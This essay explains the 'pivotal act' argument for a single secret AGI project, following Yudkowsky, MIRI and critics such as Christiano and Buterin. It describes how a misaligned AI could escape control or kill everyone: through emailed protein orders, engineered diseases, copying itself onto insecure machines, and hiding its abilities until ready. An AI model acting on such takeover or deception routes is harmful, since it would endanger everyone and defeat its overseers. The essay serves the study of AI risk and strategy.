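# The role of the pivotal act in arguments for a single closed AGI project

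## What the argument says and the terms it uses

The pivotal act argument in AI safety is about who should build the first artificial general intelligence (AGI) and what they should do with it. AGI here means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. Eliezer Yudkowsky and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in Berkeley, developed the argument. They concluded that a single project, far ahead of all others, should build a safe AGI in secret and then use it to stop anyone else from building an unsafe one. Such a project would have to give up almost all publication, which, along with outside scrutiny, is one of the usual safeguards in science.

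Suppose a careful group builds an AGI and keeps it under control, but other projects are close behind. In *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons for pessimism from June 2022, Yudkowsky guessed that two years after the leader became able to destroy the world, five other actors would be able to do it too. Sooner or later one of them would build an AGI that nobody controls, and on this view it would kill everyone. So the leader has to use its own AGI to stop the other projects while few or none of them have one. An action that does this is called a pivotal act. The argument's other demands follow from the need for such an act. The leader needs a long lead because making such a powerful system safe takes time. It needs secrecy because a stolen or published design would let a less careful group catch up. The people in command must also be trustworthy, since whoever controls the AGI can overrule everyone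 else.

Yudkowsky set out the demands in November 2017, in *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects*, an informal answer to an AI researcher who had asked what a good project would look like. MIRI (2017) included a condensed version in its fundraising appeal that December, but the full document stayed private until May 30, 2022. Rob Bensinger of MIRI said in the comments on the published text that the staff had long wanted to release it but kept failing to produce a rewrite they were happy with. *AGI Ruin* came out shortly afterwards. By then Yudkowsky had little hope for the plan. In *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, from 2021, he saw nothing that a handful of cooperating projects could do to keep someone else from building AGI "3 months or 2 years later". MIRI changed course in 2023 and now seeks an international halt, as *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy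 Update* (2024) records. Interest in a single project has continued since then. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025), for instance, includes response plans for stolen model weights and for power grabs from within, both of which worried Yudkowsky in 2017.

### AGI, alignment and the balance of power

There is no agreed threshold for AGI. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) describes AI companies' goal as AI general enough to do anything a human can do, from theoretical physics to handling a social situation. In *Position*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) proposed "levels of AGI" that grade a system on how well it performs and, separately, on how wide a range of tasks it covers. A program that beats every human at Go but can do nothing else scores very high on performance and very low on range, so it is not AGI. The pivotal act argument concerns AGI well above ordinary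 competence. The AGI in *AGI Ruin* could design working nanotechnology (machinery built at the scale of molecules), and a system could match a good accountant, lawyer and programmer without being close to able to do that.

An AGI is *aligned* if it reliably does what its operators intend, even when it is powerful enough to do otherwise. If asked to design a better battery, an aligned AGI would do so, while a misaligned one might first copy itself onto other people's computers, where nobody could switch it off before it finished the design. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky would accept a system that carries out a pivotal engineering task with a less than even chance of killing more than a billion people, which is a far lower standard than perfect values or a mathematical proof of safety. He thinks the field is not on course to meet even that standard.

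A situation is *offense-dominant* when an attacker beats a defender of equal capability and resources. Engineered disease may be an example, because the attacker needs only one pathogen that spreads, while the defender has to detect it, make a vaccine and get the vaccine to billions of people. If conflict between AGIs works like this, giving good AGI to the defenders does not protect them, and somebody has to stop the attacker beforehand. Yudkowsky's claim is slightly different, because the two sides he describes are not equally capable. He wrote in 2017 that "no aligned AGI can defend against an unconstrained superintelligence", and he expected the first aligned system to be far less capable than a superintelligence because its designers would have traded away capability to keep it transparent.

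A *decisive strategic advantage* is a capability lead large enough to let its holder impose its will on the rest of the world. A government whose AI could disable every other country's missiles and networks overnight, and keep them disabled, would have one. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report on how the United States might run such a project, describes a similar idea when it calls superintelligence a possible source of "unmatched strategic advantage" for whoever controls it. Such an advantage is a capacity, which its holder might use for conquest or not use at all, whereas a pivotal act is a particular use of power. Mayer (2023), in *Pivotal Acts might Not be What You Think they are*, complained that many people hear the term as a dystopian plan to take over the world with AGI. The complaint is fair as a point about the definition, but the gap is narrower in practice. Yudkowsky's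 2017 scenario ends with a central authority that monitors everyone else's AGI work and can veto any of it, which many people would consider a large part of taking over the world.

*Operational adequacy* is MIRI's term for the organizational standards a project must meet before anyone should trust it to build AGI, including secrecy, sound command and a serious approach to alignment. A laboratory with the best researchers and the most computers would still fail to meet these standards if a foreign intelligence service could secretly copy its code. In 2017 MIRI believed that no existing project met all of them.

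### What counts as a pivotal act

Yudkowsky defined "pivotal act" in 2015 on Arbital, a wiki of explanatory articles, as an action that "will make a large positive difference a billion years later". The long horizon excludes achievements that are merely good. Curing cancer or proving the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, does not qualify, because neither settles whether AGI will be aligned.

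Until late 2021, the word "pivotal" also covered disasters, such as a hostile AI taking over the universe. Researchers kept finding that they had no precise term for the beneficial events alone, and the old usage could badly mislead, because the *easiest* pivotal event was probably some way of destroying the world. Since then, "pivotal act" has meant only an action that ensures a win or drastically raises the probability of one. The disasters are called existential catastrophes, and Arbital groups both kinds under the term "astronomically significant events". Texts from before the change, some of them still in circulation, use "pivotal" in the older sense.

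Arbital's most instructive example concerns uploads, human minds that run as software. In it, an AGI can build molecular nanotechnology, but its designers have barred it from modeling human minds in any detail. Its operators ask it for a device that scans and runs brains, then use the device to run fifty researchers at 10,000 times normal speed, so that each gets about 27 years of thinking time per calendar day. The researchers still have to solve the alignment problem and may fail, so this does not in itself save the world. But they now have practically unlimited time to check their work, instead of having to race everyone else at equal speed. The event counts as pivotal because it drastically changes the best strategy.

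Yudkowsky also labeled the term "guarded", asking people not to stretch it because he expected them to try. In his example, a funder worried about extinction offers grants for AI safety, and an applicant would rather write about robot trucks and unemployment, a paper that is sure to get finished. The applicant therefore argues that unemployment slows growth, that slow growth makes countries hostile, and that hostile countries are harder to keep out of an arms race. Even if every step is true, the paper would be one small input among many, whereas the fifty uploads would be the only uploads in existence. Arbital makes the same point with a card game in which someone deals from a deck until an ace turns up. The aces are superintelligences, red for good and black for fatal. A card that raises the share of red aces from 10 to 90 percent is pivotal, while one that raises the chance of a red ace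 from 50 to 51 percent is highly desirable but not pivotal.

### Changing the odds and stopping the rivals

Arbital defines a pivotal act as anything that changes humanity's odds by a large amount, and its list of candidates includes making people much more intelligent. *AGI Ruin* uses the term more narrowly, for an act that prevents other people from building an unaligned AGI that destroys the world. After such an act, nobody has to hurry for fear of a rival.

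Yudkowsky's standard example of the narrow sense is "burn all GPUs", the chips on which developers train AI. He does not propose doing this, because nanomachines would have to hunt down every chip in a complicated open world, which would make the task needlessly hard to align. He uses the example as a mild overestimate of how much power an actual pivotal act would take, partly because he thinks people can't politely discuss any of the real candidates he knows of.

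MIRI's conclusions about the project depend on the narrow sense of "pivotal act". Many things might change the odds a great deal without giving one group power over the others. For example, several laboratories could develop a treatment that raises intelligence, publish the method and share it with their competitors. If it worked well enough, it would be pivotal in the broad sense, but it would not require secrecy or a two-year lead. Those are necessary only if someone has to stop unwilling rivals before they catch up.

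The upload example falls somewhere between the two. Fifty fast researchers would outpace competitors but not stop them. A competitor six months behind could still switch on an unaligned AGI six months later, although by then the uploads would have had some 5,000 years of subjective time to think about the problem. A commenter on Andrew Critch's *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* suggested that thousands of fast copies of the best thinkers could also monitor AGI projects around the world and intervene locally before anything dangerous happened, which the commenter thought more surgical than destroying property on a mass scale. With that addition, the example is also pivotal in the narrow sense.

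Stopping rivals is not automatically pivotal in the broad sense either. Arbital rates a unified world government with a powerful monitoring regime for dangerous technologies as only a borderline case, although such a government could presumably shut down any AGI project it found. In *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific* (2022), the forum writer Raemon objected to people applying the term to anything that delays AGI for a few years or decades. One reply under the post said that a six-year delay is enough if there is a second plan that needs only six years, and that otherwise the act has to delay AGI for as long as the problem turns out to require. In 2017, MIRI described the same order of events, in which somebody first ends the "acute risk period", the years when AGI might at any time cause an existential catastrophe, and humanity then uses the calm to work out what it wants.

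### Whether the term is useful

Raemon wanted people to use the term "pivotal act" correctly, but the sharpest reply to the post came from a commenter who wanted them to drop it. The commenter argued that the concept puts an artificial break in a continuous range of actions and sends people looking for heroic deeds, which seldom make complex systems safe. Heroic firefighters might save a nuclear power plant on a bad day, but the plant is safe mostly because engineers have intervened at many points and added layers of defense so that one failure does not spread. The commenter also argued that if aligned systems simply work better, developers will want alignment for commercial reasons, and the world could become safer without any event that looked important at the time.

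Bensinger, who defended the term, found this objection too general to be useful. He argued that people cannot use a rule that heroism rarely matters to recognize an exception, and that the lack of earlier pivotal acts in history is weak evidence about a technology with no precedent. He also denied that thinking in terms of pivotal acts replaces a vague problem with a harder one, because he thought the problem had always been that hard and that people notice this once they have to name a sequence of events.

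Bensinger seems right about the historical point. The power plant is a better argument than he allowed, but it doesn't fully address MIRI's concern. The layers of defense work because one operator controls the whole plant, while a careful AGI project controls nothing at its competitors' sites. Safety there would have to come from a commercial pull toward alignment, which the critic thought more likely than not but did not claim would be sufficient. Raemon took a middle position and was content for people to abandon the term so long as they did not dilute it. He said he was confused about AI strategy in general and thought a combination of smaller measures might conceivably be enough. But he thought many of the vague plans he had seen would not get the world out of the acute risk period, even in combination.

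## The case for a closed project that acts first

In its 2017 fundraising appeal, MIRI had tried to be more definite than the plans Raemon found vague. It reasoned backward from a good outcome, asking what would most likely have led to it and repeating the question until the answer was something people could do at the time.

MIRI reasoned backward from a long-run future that goes well for all sentient beings. Reaching it would require a calm period in which humanity works out what it wants, and that would first require ending the acute risk period. MIRI thought this would take a new technology, and it expected AGI to arrive before any other suitable technology. It therefore thought the most likely route was an AGI that carries out a few concrete tasks in science and engineering and has only the abilities those tasks require, since every extra ability is one more thing to align. Building such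 a system would require an operationally adequate project that reached AGI with time to spare, and developers who understood how the system broke problems down and solved them. To make this more likely, researchers could already steer the field in 2017 toward designs that are easier to understand and align.

This argument is about the most likely way to succeed, and it doesn't estimate how likely success is. Someone who survives a fall from an airplane probably landed in deep snow or thick trees, but that doesn't make jumping a good idea. In *Two clarifications about "Strategic Background"*, Rob Bensinger corrected a related misreading by at least two people, who thought the chain was MIRI's own plan to build AGI. MIRI was working only on the last link, the search for designs that people can align. The appeal also said that other, less likely paths to a good outcome deserved some of the world's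 effort.

### The five premises

The backward chain assumes that rivals with AGI are a mortal danger and that nothing gentler than a pivotal act would stop them. Yudkowsky gave his reasons for both assumptions in several texts between 2017 and 2022. The strongest version of his argument has five premises.

1. One unaligned AGI can destroy the world, and defenders with equally advanced AI cannot stop it. Yudkowsky argued in 2017 that the first aligned AGI would be unable to defend against a true superintelligence.
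2. Other projects catch up soon. When Ngo and Yudkowsky debated the difficulty of alignment in September 2021, Yudkowsky expected a "3-month to 2-year period" in which only a very few actors have AGI. In *AGI Ruin* he expected five more actors within two years.
3. At least one of them will be reckless. In a group chat the same month, Yudkowsky predicted that even if the first three groups held back, the fourth would not.
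4. No ordinary measure stops them all in time. The fourth point of *AGI Ruin* is that people can't just decide not to build AGI, because the chips are everywhere and the algorithms keep improving.
5. No act weak enough to be safe is strong enough to work. Yudkowsky closed the seventh point of *AGI Ruin* with the words "There are no pivotal weak acts."

Therefore the first project to build AGI has to use it to stop the others, and that AGI will be dangerous and take time to align.

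Yudkowsky never set the argument out in this form, and he might object to it. In a preface to his debate with Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, he asked readers not to report any of his points as the "main" one, because what he argues depends on what the other person doubts. The first and last premises are claims about what is technically possible, while the rest are forecasts about what people will do.

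### Reckless rivals

Yudkowsky illustrates the first premise with an AI that orders custom proteins by email and persuades somebody to mix them, which gives it a microscopic factory for building deadly machines. He offers this as a lower bound, because he thinks something much smarter than people would find a better way. Defenders could have AGI too, but he expects theirs to be weaker and barely under their control. No conflict between AGIs has ever happened, so he has to argue this from general considerations.

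Yudkowsky's estimates of how soon rivals would catch up are guesses, and he showed no calculation for them. The range of three months to two years was his best case, in which people had already resolved many other social difficulties. He illustrated it in the 2021 chat with a scenario in which DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, reaches AGI first. Unless China or France steals the code immediately, somebody else reaches AGI a year later, and if that is the AI company Anthropic, it may also show restraint. After two years, AGI starts to reach Facebook's laboratory, home hobbyists, and intelligence agencies that copy the code from one another. He did not see how the world could survive past that point.

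One participant objected that nobody wants an unaligned AGI, only the benefits of automated intelligence, so a careful project might remove its rivals' motive by supplying those benefits. Yudkowsky replied that many developers would build one anyway, because they would find it exciting or profitable and would not expect it to destroy the world. On this account, a developer could be reckless through a mistaken belief, without malice. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) analyzes the general problem. If several people can each take a step that affects everyone, and each acts on an honest judgment of the common good, someone will take the step more often than is best, because it only takes the most optimistic of them to act.

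A simple formula shows how the danger grows with the number of actors. If each of N actors has a probability p of launching an unaligned AGI, and they decide independently, the probability that at least one does so is

1 − (1 − p)^N

If p is 2 percent, the total risk is about 10 percent with five actors and about 64 percent with fifty. These figures are only illustrative, since nobody has measured p. Risk also accumulates over time, so a world of fairly careful developers would be safe only for a while. Five actors who each run a 2 percent risk every year also reach a total of about 64 percent after ten years. To keep the total for fifty actors below 10 percent, each would have to limit its own risk to about 0.2 percent.

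Independence is a strong assumption. Developers read the same papers and hire from the same pool of researchers, so they may all be right or all be wrong. If they were perfectly alike, the risk from fifty of them would still be 2 percent, the same as from one. But the actors who arrive late are probably less careful than the leaders, in which case p rises with N. Yudkowsky expected a much higher risk than 2 percent. If the fourth group is typically the one that goes ahead, p is roughly one in four, and the risk from five actors is about 76 percent.

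### Why nothing milder would do

In the fourth premise, an ordinary measure is anything that leaves some rivals able to refuse, such as persuasion, a pact between companies or a law in one country. Yudkowsky argued in *AGI Ruin* that such measures only buy time. Even if every powerful actor held back, weaker ones would eventually build AGI, because doing so would take a shrinking share of the world's computing power.

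A participant in the 2021 chat suggested encouraging public fear of AGI research, and another pointed out that public disapproval had probably slowed the genetic modification of humans by more than three months. Yudkowsky answered that public fear is powerful, but the people who stir it up can't control where it leads. He thought officials might conclude that their own country has to build AGI first. He also asked what a two-year delay would be for if everyone dies at the end of it. He was less dismissive of diplomacy, and thought security officials might convince their foreign counterparts that stealing AGI code and running it is as bad as a full nuclear launch. In a preface added at Andrew Critch's prompting, he said that at least some of the leading people at DeepMind and Anthropic seemed likely to prefer coordinating to destroying the world. He was pessimistic about what happens once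 the technology has spread beyond them.

*AGI Ruin* contains one exception to the premise. The time limit would lift if progress in computer hardware and software stopped completely worldwide. In 2022 Yudkowsky mentioned this only to show how far away it was, but MIRI now works for something close to it. In *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, the organization judged effective government action more likely than it had before, so its current strategy amounts to trying to make the fourth premise false. Governments had not come close to a serious response by August 2025, according to *Won't the situation get better once governments get more involved?*, a page on the companion site to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares.

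The fifth premise matters most to the shape of the project, because a pivotal act that needed only a weak AI would remove much of the danger and delay. Yudkowsky argues that people cannot stop every AGI project without help, since those running the other projects are about as capable as they are. An AI that enables them to do so must therefore work out something its operators could not, and were not close to working out. He argues that a system this capable is not weak enough to be safe for that reason alone. He compares it to a nuclear core, which melts down unless engineers actively maintain the properties that keep it stable. He adds that building something as safe as a sponge would not prevent Facebook's laboratory from destroying the world six months later.

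Yudkowsky tests alignment proposals against his placeholder act, "melt all GPUs". He asks how a given method would help to align a system that could shut down every GPU in the world. Many proposals fail immediately, either because the resulting system could not do anything so powerful or because a system that could would not be easy to align. Below the text he released in 2022, he gave a slightly milder version, in which the AGI melts only computing clusters with more than four GPUs. He understandably refuses to name the act he really has in mind, but this makes the premise hard to check, because outsiders can't judge how powerful a system that act would require or whether it would work.

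In the 2021 debate, Ngo proposed a gentler pivotal act, which was to use AI to make progress on alignment faster than people can. Yudkowsky thought this would be more dangerous than having an AI engineer nanotechnology, because the AI would have to write AI code and model human psychology in great detail. Ngo then suggested that an AI might understand the world better than people do while being much less inclined to pursue goals in it. For example, a system that had learned only to prove theorems might become far better at it than any mathematician without pursuing any goals outside mathematics.

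Ngo and Yudkowsky were closer on this point than one might expect. Yudkowsky imagined aliens who would hand over an aligned superintelligence in exchange for a machine-readable proof of the ABC conjecture, a famous problem in number theory. In that world, he said, a shallow system that had memorized a huge number of proof patterns would be a plausible but uncertain way to reach safety. He would be extremely interested in any real pivotal act that needed only theorems, but he denied that "help us solve alignment" resembles such a task. He thought Ngo underestimated how much proving hard theorems has in common with manipulating people, since humans use the same general abilities for both.

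Some tasks are out of reach because they would take people too many hours, and a large number of fairly ordinary AIs might supply those hours. This leaves a gap in Yudkowsky's inference that tasks people cannot do now would require a dangerous mind. Bensinger sketched something like this alternative in the comments in 2022. His system would do vast amounts of reasoning at the level of a junior Google engineer, with rare, short bursts at the level of the mathematician John von Neumann. It would think only about a small cube of space, where it would build one particular machine. He thought that developers who could be sure of all these limits could plausibly save the world, and would probably not destroy it if they failed. The commenter johnswentworth objected that nanotechnology in a one-meter cube might give off as much waste heat as a nuclear weapon, and Bensinger agreed that this would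 be frightening if the system were as smart as physically possible.

Bensinger's sketch suggests that a pivotal act might take much less than a superintelligence, but it does not refute the premise. The system in the sketch is safe because its developers control what it thinks about, rather than because it is weak, and nobody knows how to achieve that control.

### The year before the act

The premises explain why someone must act. The argument that the project needs a lead also assumes a period when the AGI is already dangerous but not yet usable. In Yudkowsky's 2017 scenario, this period lasts at least a year, during which nobody can align the system well enough for even the smallest act that would suffice. But anyone with the code could remove the safety features, trade transparency for capability, run the system at full power and destroy the world. The careful project has to get through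 this period before a careless one has a dangerous AGI too.

*Brainstorm of things that could force an AI team to burn their lead*, a list from July 2017, describes problems that could take a leading team months to fix. In it, an imaginary company called DeepAI has built a system with an extension of ordinary machine learning, and could have it improving itself without limit within a year if it did not care about the consequences. Its programmers want an alarm that goes off when the system has certain kinds of thoughts, but those thoughts turn out not to take a form that another program can classify. When they try to stop the system from thinking too hard about geopolitics, it stops being able to think at all, because one part of it managed internal resources by having another part consider hypothetical geopolitical questions. Later they find that their intended pivotal act would require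 detailed modeling of human minds, so they have to pick a different act and retrain the system.

When the list came out, its author warned that it was narrow and that the real trouble would come earlier and be more embarrassing. The developers might get a few glimpses of the system's thoughts, see that it was trying to kill everyone, and have no idea how to change that. This matters for the argument because a lead of a year or two is valuable to a team working through a long list of faults but does little for one that doesn't know where to start.

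On Arbital, Yudkowsky roughly estimated how much longer a responsible project would take than one that cuts every corner. He assumed that both had the same ideas and computing power, and that the responsible project hurried where it could but kept its chance of success above 25 percent. He expected the responsible project to take at least 50 percent longer or two years longer, whichever is less. If the reckless project takes one year from a given point, the responsible one needs a head start of at least six months. If the reckless project takes four years or longer, the responsible one needs at least two years. He thought this extra time was ordinary, like the extra time engineers spend on a space probe that nobody can repair after launch.

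Hiring more people might not shorten the wait. *A note about differential technological development* distinguishes work that many people can do in parallel from work that has to be done one step at a time. Alignment seems to need both, and the note predicted that there would be at most a handful of years for the step-by-step work once early AGI exists.

The shortage of time also explains why Yudkowsky wanted the first AGI to do one limited task rather than implement coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), his proposal that an AI should do what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly. Bensinger's example of a limited task is to put two strawberries that are identical down to their cells on a plate, without causing a disaster. The researcher Vanessa Kosoy questioned whether this is easier than CEV. She argued that what an agent wants may be a natural concept with a short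 mathematical description, whereas the idea of an undesirable side effect contains a great deal of hidden complexity. Bensinger granted that the limited task might not be strictly easier. But he did not think anyone could get CEV working within a few months or years of the first AGI, and he feared that a rushed attempt could lead to suffering on a vast scale.

The 2017 document rates a project with a one-year lead as "improving" on resources and requires a two-year lead for "adequate". By 2021 Yudkowsky no longer believed that two years would be enough without some technical miracle. He and Soares have since given up the idea of a race altogether. Another page on the site for their book, *Isn't it smarter to rush ahead and make sure good guys have the lead?*, answers its title with a flat no, on the grounds that nobody is close to knowing how to make a superintelligence safe, whoever builds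 it. The danger from rivals is unchanged, but Yudkowsky and Soares no longer hope that the leader could finish in time.

### Why the project must be closed

A lead is only useful if it lasts, and a leak can end it quickly. In the 2017 document, research closure means limiting what the project's own people publish or pass on, and operational security (opsec) means preventing theft by others. Leaked code and leaked ideas would do different kinds of damage.

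Yudkowsky thought the world would automatically end if the code leaked widely during the dangerous year. He thought this outcome was still extremely likely if the code reached only a few intelligence services or commercial spies, because at least one of the governments involved would reason incorrectly about alignment, and each would fear that the others were about to run the system. In an example he gave in 2021, Chinese, Russian and French spies all steal a copy. China and Russia sensibly decide not to run it, but France gives it to three French companies, and everybody dies. Fear of theft could also be fatal if it pushed the original builders to act before they were ready.

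Leaked ideas take longer to have an effect. Yudkowsky expected that if a project's key insights got out, others could build an unsafe AGI with a tenth of the labor and in less time. If the careful project needed a thousand person-years, an imitator would need a hundred. He did not explain that figure, but it is plausible that copying takes much less work than discovery. The imitator also skips the safety work.

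Closure has to start early for the same reason. Yudkowsky argued that if a project published freely until its system was obviously about to become an AGI, almost all the necessary pieces would already be public, and somebody else could finish the job in three more months. He thought the ordinary incentives of science made such publishing hard to avoid. Researchers earn status and salaries by announcing a result, describing how they got it, and then releasing the code and the trained model, and each step helps competitors more. He wanted laboratories to let people keep discoveries to themselves without losing promotions.

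Keeping ideas from outsiders would not be enough either, he reasoned, because if 150 employees know an idea, one of them will eventually mention it over a beer. The 2017 standard for adequate closure therefore requires that everyone on the project agree with closure and that information go only to those who need it. Operational security should be strong enough that a major government could not secretly steal the code without an unusual effort. Staff go through screening like that for government security clearances, and the AGI runs in a guarded server room with no connection to outside networks, not on rented cloud computers.

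In its 2017 appeal, MIRI said it aimed to share new insights about alignment with leading and rising developers. Mitchell Porter, a commenter on the document, wanted to go much further. He hoped that researchers would work out how to implement something like CEV before AGI arrived and then spread the method widely, so that whoever built AGI first would know what to do. That plan needs no pivotal act or closed project, at least if the method leaves nothing dangerous for a careless developer to build. Bensinger replied that an AGI fully aligned with human values would take decades of practical experience with earlier AGI systems, whose bugs nobody can foresee. If he is right, the method cannot exist before the dangerous period begins. Porter's plan also depends on every developer choosing to use the method, which contradicts the third premise.

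### Why the people in command must be trustworthy

A project's leaders could ruin the plan by releasing the AGI before the act or misusing it afterward. For the period before the act, the 2017 document requires everyone in the chain of command, including every board member, to understand how hard and dangerous alignment is. It also says the board should not object if the technical leaders prepare to erase the disks in case the board suddenly decides to publish the AI. Yudkowsky's examples of the wrong attitude were Google co-founder Larry Page, who he thought expected AGI to be friendly automatically, and Elon Musk, who in 2015 had apparently wanted to make superhuman AI open source.

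The requirement for the period afterward follows from the weakness of the first aligned AGI. Its operators can barely keep it from creating something dangerous, and it has no unobtrusive way to check that other people's AGIs are harmless. If the operators want AGI to do more good, running the extra tasks on their own system is far simpler and safer than letting others run their own AGIs. Every use of superhuman science and engineering then has what Yudkowsky called a "single effective veto point". Even if other groups may use AGI under tight monitoring, whoever monitors them can still veto what they do.

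Its holders could stop anyone from uploading a human mind, enhancing human intelligence or building a better AGI, and nobody could overrule them. Yudkowsky worried about a universe in which 99.9 percent of thinking beings have no civil rights because somebody on Earth decided, or voted, that emulated minds are not people. He thought this was plausibly much worse than extinction. The document therefore calls for a "common good commitment" as well as trustworthy command. Bensinger explained in *Two clarifications about "Strategic Background"* that this commitment includes moral humility, so that the operators do not rush to carry out every idea that sounds good to them.

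Outsiders would find the demand for an "alignment mindset" the hardest to check. Yudkowsky wanted a technical leader who could invent deep new safety measures and who had nearly unlimited influence inside the project. He thought people without this ability could not reliably recognize it in others, and said that in practice the plan more or less required trusting him or Soares, or possibly the researcher Paul Christiano. He may have been right about how rare the skill is, but a board or government without it would have to take his claim on faith, and a confident person who was wrong could make the same claim.

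### What "single" means

People often summarize the argument as a case for a single AGI project. That could mean that one project leads, that all projects merge into one, or that one group holds the veto afterward. The premises support some of these more than others.

They support a single leader most directly. Someone has to be a year or more ahead, though the others can still exist until the act. Even on this point, *AGI Ruin* is less strict than the summary. It says the act must happen while the number of actors with AGI is "few or one", so two or three laboratories that trusted one another could in principle carry it out together.

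A merger might help produce a leader. In 2017 Yudkowsky thought that anyone who wanted an adequate lead would have to pull ahead of DeepMind, merge with it, or persuade its head, Demis Hassabis, to keep more research private. The best outcome he thought conceivable was one major project that good people join and that much of the research community thinks it unwise to compete with. But a merged project is only as secure as the less secure of the two laboratories. If one screens its staff closely and the other only has them sign confidentiality agreements, the merged laboratory will have unscreened staff.

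The veto, by contrast, comes from the pivotal act. A group could hold it after winning a race against twenty competitors, and a worldwide merger would not determine who controlled the result.

The document goes one step beyond the good project to a global Manhattan Project, which it labels "unrealistic". This project would have far more researchers and computing power than anyone else, so it could spend ten extra years on alignment and choose transparency over capability whenever the two conflicted. Yudkowsky imagined that more competent civilizations would build AGI this way. But he wrote that nobody on Earth could set up such a project with trustworthy people in charge, and he advised against trying. The attempt would create another dangerous competitor, and if that competitor aligned its AGI, the people likely to be in command could use it to cause suffering on an astronomical scale. He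 suggested much smaller projects instead. DeepMind might set up a closed group with good security and its own trustworthy command, or a wealthy person might found a new organization with whichever OpenAI researchers could pass the screening.

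## The case that defenders with equally strong AI can hold off attackers

The closed project that Yudkowsky wanted would exist to carry out one act, and that act is necessary only if one unaligned AGI can destroy a world that also contains aligned ones. Paul Christiano (2022), in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, wrote that the idea of a pivotal act "seems misguided". He agrees that powerful AI could permanently disempower humanity, perhaps in an abrupt coup, and that people would have very little chance of controlling a server farm full of extremely powerful unaligned systems. He disagrees with Yudkowsky mostly about what else will exist by the time anyone has such a server farm.

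### Many small reductions in risk

Christiano expects AI to improve gradually, because developers keep training their systems to do impressive things, which selects against systems that hide their abilities and wait. He expects that before any AI can design molecular nanotechnology, earlier systems will have done slightly less impressive things, and will either have killed people in more ordinary ways or have greatly advanced human science. He thinks Yudkowsky's stories describe what would happen if an extraordinarily powerful AI magically appeared in today's world.

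Christiano expects aligned AI to reduce the danger from unaligned AI in several ways. It speeds up alignment research, at first by suggesting ideas and pointing out their faults. He does not think this solves the problem, since the same systems also speed up the rest of AI research, but he expects them to be useful for alignment well before they are catastrophically dangerous. Aligned AI can also help people demonstrate convincingly how dangerous an unaligned system would be, which might move governments that ignore abstract warnings. And it can use up what Christiano calls "free energy", the opportunities an unaligned AI would need to grow explosively. For example, if aligned systems have already found and closed the security holes in badly secured computers, a rogue AI has fewer machines to copy itself onto.

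None of these measures has to be decisive. For illustration, if three independent measures each halved the risk, an eighth of it would remain. That would be a pivotal change in Arbital's broad sense, but no single act would have produced it, and no project would have needed power over the others.

Christiano also objected to the act on political grounds. Many of Yudkowsky's candidates would give an AI laboratory overwhelming hard power to use for a limited purpose, such as restricting access to powerful computers. The laboratory could use the same power to dictate a new world order, so existing states would correctly see it as a threat to their existence. Christiano thought Yudkowsky greatly underestimated how hard a covert takeover would be and how strongly governments would respond. Andrew Critch has raised similar objections. Christiano granted that winning such restrictions by ordinary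 political means would be an unusual success. But he gave it a much higher probability than Yudkowsky gave humanity's survival overall, which makes it odd to prefer a route that requires building the dangerous system.

Christiano warned that he was mostly stating these disagreements without arguing for them. He also conceded that in 2019 he had given even odds that humanity would rise to a new challenge with very large stakes, and that COVID-19 had lowered his confidence. This concession weakens his position, because demonstrations of danger only help if somebody acts on them.

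### What Bensinger and Christiano each assume

In an online exchange with Rob Bensinger, Christiano said he wanted aligned AI that could run factories, write software and manage armed forces about as well as unaligned AI, so that most people could hold their own against a smaller coalition using unaligned AI freely. It would also help negotiate and enforce agreements between laboratories, make policy and respond to new technological risks. He called this "competitive" alignment, meaning the safe version of a system is about as useful as the unsafe one. He thought researchers should keep this goal in mind day to day instead of imagining how their AI would perform one particular feat.

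Bensinger replied that even if aligned systems were exactly as powerful as the strongest unaligned ones five years after the invention of AGI, their owners would have to carry out a pivotal act immediately or die. "Equal capability doesn't solve the problem when attackers are advantaged," he wrote. In his view, a world without such an act survives only if, by luck, no misaligned system finds a way to kill everyone.

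Christiano thought the phrase "just happen" assumed too much, since one could say the same of terrorists. He expected people to respond to destructive technologies as they appeared by building protection against particular threats, starting with biological ones. He also expected states to use laws and treaties to restrict access to particular technologies. Where narrow agreements couldn't work, he expected people to aim for broader ones and maybe a strong world government. He thought such a government would come eventually, but more likely through gradual political change or conflict between states than through a laboratory taking over the world.

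Christiano also thought that time should be measured by how much thinking gets done, which he calls "subjective time", rather than in calendar years. If AI does most of the world's thinking, five calendar years may contain as much research and negotiation as people would otherwise do in thousands. He expected treaties to be only a stopgap, but thought they might last for subjective centuries. By then, a far more capable society would have to find something better.

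Bensinger has to assume that at some level of technology one attacker can kill everyone, that the world reaches this level before its defenses and institutions adapt, and that some AI or person would then do it. Christiano has to assume more about alignment. He needs someone to find a method that barely reduces performance, and enough developers to adopt it that aligned systems hold most of the world's resources. He also has to assume that the danger grows gradually. One participant pointed out that if a single system could suddenly gain enormous power, by improving itself or seizing computers, aligned systems that were only competitive at ordinary tasks wouldn't help. Another asked why we should expect regulators to notice in time if several groups reach world-destroying capabilities at once.

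Subjective time helps Christiano's argument less than it seems to. AI would speed up weapons development as much as defense, but anything that requires human consent would still move at human speed. An AI could draft a treaty in a minute, but a parliament might still take a year to ratify it. His scenario works best if people let AI do much of the governing as well as the research, which makes it even more important that the AI is aligned.

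### Buterin and the second-strongest AI

Vitalik Buterin's *My response to AI 2027* (2025) describes possible defenses in much more detail. Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, was answering *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others. In its worse ending, a misaligned AI called Consensus-1 covers the prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels. In mid-2030 it silently infects almost everyone with engineered diseases, then triggers them with a chemical spray. Buterin objected that the leading AI gains godlike powers while everyone else's defenses stay roughly where they are. He argued that if the strongest AI can turn forests and fields into factories by 2030, the second-strongest can put sensors, lamps and filters into the world's buildings by then.

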